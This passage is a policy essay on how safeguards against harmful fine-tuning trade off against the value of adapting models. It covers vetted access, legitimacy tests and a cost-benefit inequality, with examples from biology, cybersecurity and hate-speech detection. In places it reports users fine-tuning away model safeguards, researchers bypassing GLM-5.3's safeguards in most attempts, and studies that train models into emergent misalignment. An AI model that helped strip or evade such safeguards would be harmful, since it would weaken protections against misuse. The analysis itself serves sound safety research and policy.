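Anthropic offers some customers different safeguards without requiring them to train a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the company can offer it to all users. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs.

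For near-domain work, access to Mythos can remove one common reason for fine-tuning. Suppose Fable refuses a vaccine laboratory's questions about how a virus enters cells. With an open-weight model, the laboratory might fine-tune away the refusals, which could also remove other safeguards. With Anthropic's model, it can apply for access to Mythos instead. If Anthropic approves the application, the laboratory needs no training data and avoids the forgetting that further training can cause.

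The arrangement also suggests a way to protect a model without making it harder to adapt. If Fable and Mythos have the same weights, the safeguards that distinguish them must lie outside the weights, perhaps in filters on requests and answers. Such filters would not affect how well the model learns, but they work only while the developer runs the model. Running it also lets Anthropic end a customer's access, which the developer of a model locked with a key cannot do.

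OpenAI seems to have something similar for cybersecurity. In its shutdown schedule, it advises users of gpt-5.5-cyber-preview to move to the most capable cyber model "available to you", which implies that different customers have access to different models.

Vetted access changes what a model will do for a customer, but it doesn't add to the information the model has. Mythos might answer more of a laboratory's questions, but it would have no information about the laboratory's unpublished experiments unless someone put them in the prompt. GlobalFoundries' difficulty was likewise unfamiliar code rather than refusals. Vetting also leaves the developer to decide who gets access. The two programs cover life sciences and cybersecurity, so they offer no obvious route for a small website that wants to detect hate speech or a community that wants a model in its own language.

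### What model reports tell customers

Developers often publish a technical report or a model card, which is a shorter summary of a model's training, tests and limitations. If developers measured whether safety work had made a model harder to fine-tune, they could report the result in these documents, and customers could use it when choosing a model to adapt.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that handles images and text. The model's third training phase included four public safety datasets, which covered detecting hateful content, refusing harmful requests and reasoning safely under hostile prompts. In an automated test of its text answers against safety policies, the model scored 1.4%, presumably the share of answers that broke them.

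A hospital or a website can't learn from that figure how well the model will adapt. The safety data might even help with some tasks. One of the four datasets, Hateful Memes, trains a model to recognize hateful combinations of pictures and words, which is close to what a moderation team needs. The refusal examples might hinder that work if they make the model reluctant to discuss such material.

Microsoft could find out by repeating the third phase with neutral data as a control. The comparison need not take much compute. Testing two versions on three tasks with five random seeds would take about 90 GPU-hours, at the three GPU-hours per LoRA run in the *TuneAhead* experiments. A 15-billion-parameter model that handles images would probably need more GPU-hours per run, and the search for good settings and the repeated third phase would probably add to the total.

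Developers already make related comparisons for their own purposes. While choosing Phi-4's pretraining data, Abdin and colleagues found that mixtures with more synthetic text did slightly better on benchmarks than the one they eventually used, by at most 0.8 points on average in a shorter training run. Most of this gap disappeared after post-training, and they suggest that future work should choose pretraining data with its effects after post-training in mind. A developer could likewise judge each version of its safety data by the results after a customer's fine-tuning as well as before it.

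## How much should fine-tunability count against safety?

Fine-tunability should count for a lot when misuse would do limited harm, and for much less when misuse could kill many people and the safeguard would prevent it. In between, its weight depends on how many legitimate users work on subjects close to the blocked one, and on whether the developer can offer them another way to get what they need. No one has measured the social value of fine-tuning well enough to say exactly how much of it is worth giving up for a given gain in safety.

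### What makes fine-tuning legitimate?

A developer could judge a fine-tuning project's legitimacy by the user's purpose, the training data, the user's identity or the behaviour of the resulting model. These tests give different results for some ordinary projects.

| Project | Purpose | Training data | Identity | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | Harmless | Looks harmful | Often hard to check | Harmless |
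| Vaccine research | Harmless | Unclear | Usually easy to check | Possibly dangerous |
| Defensive security | Harmless | Looks harmful | Usually easy to check | Dangerous in other hands |
| Deliberately flawed model for safety research | Harmless | Looks harmful | Varies | Harmful by design |

A hate-speech detector has to learn from hateful posts, so a filter that searches for abusive language would reject its training data. A developer could see that the detector is harmless from its behaviour, since it only outputs a label, or from the data, by looking at what the model learns to produce. Pairing each post with the label "hateful" trains a detector, while pairing a prompt with the post trains a model to write abuse. Content detectors are in demand. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and the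 most downloaded one detects explicit images. Presumably its developers needed explicit images to train it.

If a vaccine group fine-tunes a model on how a virus enters cells, the model can then explain this to anyone. It might therefore do worryingly well on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if nobody in the group ever asks it a dangerous question.

Defensive security is an even harder case. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely intertwined, and they leave open whether filtering training data can limit one without limiting the other. A security team may want a model that writes working exploits, to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. An attacker wants the same model, and the two cases differ only in who the user is and what they intend to do.

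Anthropic used identity to decide who could access Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyber exploits on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure shows the value of access to a capable model, but it is little evidence of how valuable fine-tuning one would be.

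Safety researchers sometimes train a model to behave badly on purpose. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The team fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, and GPT-4.1, which they chose because it was the largest frontier model they could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI is withdrawing that service, so outside researchers will no longer be able to use it for such experiments.

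Such a project fails the tests for both data and behaviour, yet most people would accept it as long as the flawed model stays in the laboratory. Containment should therefore be a fifth test. It also matters for the security team and the vaccine group, because their models become dangerous mainly if they leak.

Judging by purpose would give the right answer in every case, but nobody can observe purpose, and an attacker can claim to work on vaccines. The other tests are best treated as evidence about purpose. Identity is good evidence when the user is a hospital or a university, but poor evidence when the user is a two-person website or an independent researcher. It also fails when a trusted employee is dishonest.

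A company that trains models on its own servers can combine all this evidence, but it can't once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by over 30 countries, warns that it then becomes difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones. A defence built into the weights can respond only to the training itself, so it amounts to a test of the data, which is the test most likely to block all four of these users.

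Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. Rosati and colleagues leave this to the developer in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, where harm is "defined by the defender". They acknowledge that any definition might protect some groups at the expense of others. They also suggest that future work could block training in fields that are risky without being harmful, such as health, law and finance. This could prevent a hospital from fine-tuning a model for its ordinary work.

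### The argument for giving adaptability weight

The argument has four premises:

1. People gain something valuable by adapting models.
2. They cannot get all of it in other ways, such as by writing better prompts.
3. Some safeguards reduce it.
4. People who lose it have a reason to remove the safeguard, or to switch to a model without one.

If these premises hold, a developer who ignores fine-tunability will underestimate a safeguard's drawbacks and may overestimate how much it protects. Developers would then need to count the loss of fine-tunability, though it may not be large enough to change their decision.

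The evidence for the third premise is uneven. Toxicity filters clearly made models worse at learning to detect abuse, but nobody has published the same comparison for vaccine research. Several defences also did not visibly worsen performance on tasks far from the blocked subject.

The fourth premise comes from Rosati and colleagues, who argue that if a defence blocked harmless training, people with no bad intentions would be under strong social pressure to undo it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need only download it. So a laboratory that breaks a defence to study vaccines, and then shares its model, could save attackers from having to break the defence themselves.

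This is a prediction, and the available evidence is only partly relevant. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, which shows that many users are willing to do so. But those safeguards were mostly refusals, and people may have removed them because they disliked being refused, not because the safeguards kept them from training the model. The pressure to remove a defence also matters less if nobody can undo it.

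Rosati and colleagues call trainability an "optional condition", and they are right that security doesn't require it. The case for trainability has to rest on its value to users and how they would react to losing it.

Safety is also a reason to keep models trainable. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that users can fine-tune a model to add guardrails or correct outdated knowledge. A model that resists all training is hard to repair. This matters most for open weights, since the developer can't recall a flawed copy and depends on other people to fix it.

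### Who fine-tunes open models, and what do they gain?

Many people fine-tune open models, but the published figures show much more about the number of models than about the benefits. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face and found valid files for LoRA or similar lightweight methods in 49,982 of them, about 6%. The count leaves out models whose owners trained all the parameters, and those that companies and hospitals keep private. In a survey described in McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents' organizations used an open-source AI model, but an organization can use a model without training it.

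*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the versions other people built from them. The share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A safeguard that made Qwen harder to fine-tune would therefore affect most of the people who publish adaptations.

The same figures suggest that those people can switch models easily. They moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen within about two years, following better models and a wider choice of sizes. They might leave just as quickly if a safeguard made a model learn less well, and the replacement might have weaker safeguards. No one has seen a safeguard cause this, so it remains a guess about their motives.

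The best source on users' motives is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026). It analysed discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members wanted privacy, a model that no company could change or withdraw, freedom to experiment, and a way around restrictions they regarded as censorship. The amount they had to learn put some people off. Forum enthusiasts are not typical users, and the first two benefits come from running a model locally, so users would still have them even if nobody could fine-tune it.

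Official assessments often mention support for minority languages as a benefit of fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it alongside legal drafting and medical note-taking. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that as people build on each other's models, the model descriptions on Hugging Face drift from many languages towards English alone. Members of r/LocalLLaMA also thought that proprietary systems handled multiple languages better. These descriptions are often incomplete, and one good model in a neglected language could matter more than a hundred extra English ones. Still, the trend suggests that this benefit is less common than official reports imply.

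Evidence about the gains from fine-tuning comes mainly from single projects, such as Emory's 18-point improvement in reading head-CT reports. Researchers and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and direct tuning often makes finished models worse. Nobody has published the numbers needed to estimate the total value across all users, which include how many projects succeed, how much better they are than a well-prompted model, and what each improvement is worth.

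### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that one catastrophe could outweigh the loss of any number of useful customizations. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, thousands of better radiology tools would not make up for it. Customized models have also already contributed to severe harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

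This objection is sound where a safeguard substantially reduces the chance of such harm. It doesn't justify every safety restriction, because many harmful outputs are neither catastrophic nor hard to obtain elsewhere. A 2024 report on open model weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. A safeguard can prevent only that added risk, so its benefit may be small even when the harm is terrible.

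Another objection is that prompting, or retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt, may replace fine-tuning. OpenAI cited improvements in prompting as a reason for closing its fine-tuning service. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) is a counterexample in an area where one might expect prompts to be enough. But the open model in that study had only 1 billion parameters, and small models tend to follow instructions less well. Even if prompts can replace most training in style or format, they are less likely to replace training in a skill.

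Retrieval helps attackers as well as legitimate users, so where it makes up for knowledge a model lacks, a safeguard restricts legitimate users less but also protects less against attackers. The two groups might not benefit equally. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, so a model without background knowledge might use documents less well than a model with it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

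One objection to the safeguards is that they are hard to justify if they don't last, because they still burden legitimate users after the protection has gone. But even a delay can be useful if defenders use the time. For example, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months before the Chinese company Z.AI made GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar kinds of ability, available.

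### A rough test for a safeguard

These considerations fit into one inequality. A safeguard is worth having, on average, if

$$s\,p\,H > (1 - a)\,N L$$

On the left, $H$ is the harm from a serious misuse, $p$ is how much the model raises the yearly chance of that misuse, and $s$ is the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes. On the right, $N$ is the number of legitimate users the safeguard hinders, $L$ is the average yearly loss to each, and $a$ is the share of that loss they can avoid by other means, such as vetted access or retrieval.

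The table uses invented numbers. In each row, $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and each hindered user loses \$5,000 a year.

| Harm from misuse | Risk removed | Users hindered | Loss avoided by other means | Expected harm prevented | Loss to users | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 billion | 50% | 2,000 | None | \$5 million | \$10 million | No |
| \$100 billion | 50% | 2,000 | 80% | \$5 million | \$2 million | Yes |
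| \$1 trillion | 50% | 2,000 | None | \$50 million | \$10 million | Yes |
| \$1 trillion | 50% | 20,000 | None | \$50 million | \$100 million | No |
| \$1 trillion | 50% | 20,000 | 80% | \$50 million | \$20 million | Yes |
| \$1 trillion | 1% | 2,000 | 80% | \$1 million | \$2 million | No |

More severe potential harm favours the safeguard, and more near-domain users count against it. Vetted access can reverse the answer even if neither changes. Developers should worry about the last row, where a safeguard that removes almost none of the risk fails the test even when the possible harm is enormous and most users have an alternative.

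The inequality is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. Estimates of $p$ could differ by a factor of a thousand, which would outweigh everything else in the table. Money is a poor measure of mass death, and most of the people who would suffer from an attack are not those who gain from fine-tuning. Someone who thinks a society should pay extra to avoid catastrophes can give $H$ more weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, so judging each model separately can also mislead.

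### Toxic language, pathogens and hacking

Fine-tunability deserves the most weight when the harm at issue is toxic language. Many websites and researchers need models that understand abuse, and small sites may have no credentials that a developer could check. Abusive text is also easy to produce without AI, so making a model hard to fine-tune on it prevents little harm.

Dangerous biology is nearly the opposite case, because the possible harm is extreme and the legitimate users are fewer and mostly work for institutions that a developer can verify. A durable safeguard could be worth a substantial loss of fine-tunability, especially if it targets only a narrow set of laboratory methods.

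In cybersecurity, the potential harm is severe, but the number of near-domain users is also very large, since almost every organization has systems to defend. GLM-5.3 shows how difficult it is to balance the two. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but they accept that its abilities can help defenders.

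Z.AI used a form of vetted access. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, describe how selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, and the company published the full weights later. Staged release gives defenders some time, but the vetting ends once anyone can download the model. It temporarily makes the left side of the inequality larger and has no lasting effect on either side.

The time a safeguard gains is likely to be short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A safeguard on one open model also loses much of its value when another developer releases an equally capable model without it, yet users of the first model would still face any loss of fine-tunability.

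### What official assessments recommend

Official bodies have avoided a general answer. In 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes slightly further, saying that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recognizes that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, and that keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

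Tse and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three zones. A developer releases the weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. If the risk is tolerable only with further protection, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and if it is unacceptable, the developer suspends the release. They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't control what happens to it after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

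These proposals mainly concern whether to release weights, and to whom. The zones also help a developer who has decided to release weights choose which safeguards to build in. If a model would be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, a safeguard that makes it hard to train removes almost no risk, so it is not worth any loss of adaptability.

Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of the downloads they tracked, although automated systems inflate the figures for small models. If developers reserved training-resistant safeguards for the few most capable models, most hospitals and websites could still fine-tune the models they use as easily as before. However, size is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained on viral DNA might need more protection than a much larger chatbot.

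For now, developers largely make these decisions themselves. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Without outside scrutiny, a developer has more reason to notice misuse than lost benefits, because a public scandal about misuse hurts the developer, while a vaccine group's quiet failure to adapt a model has little effect on it.
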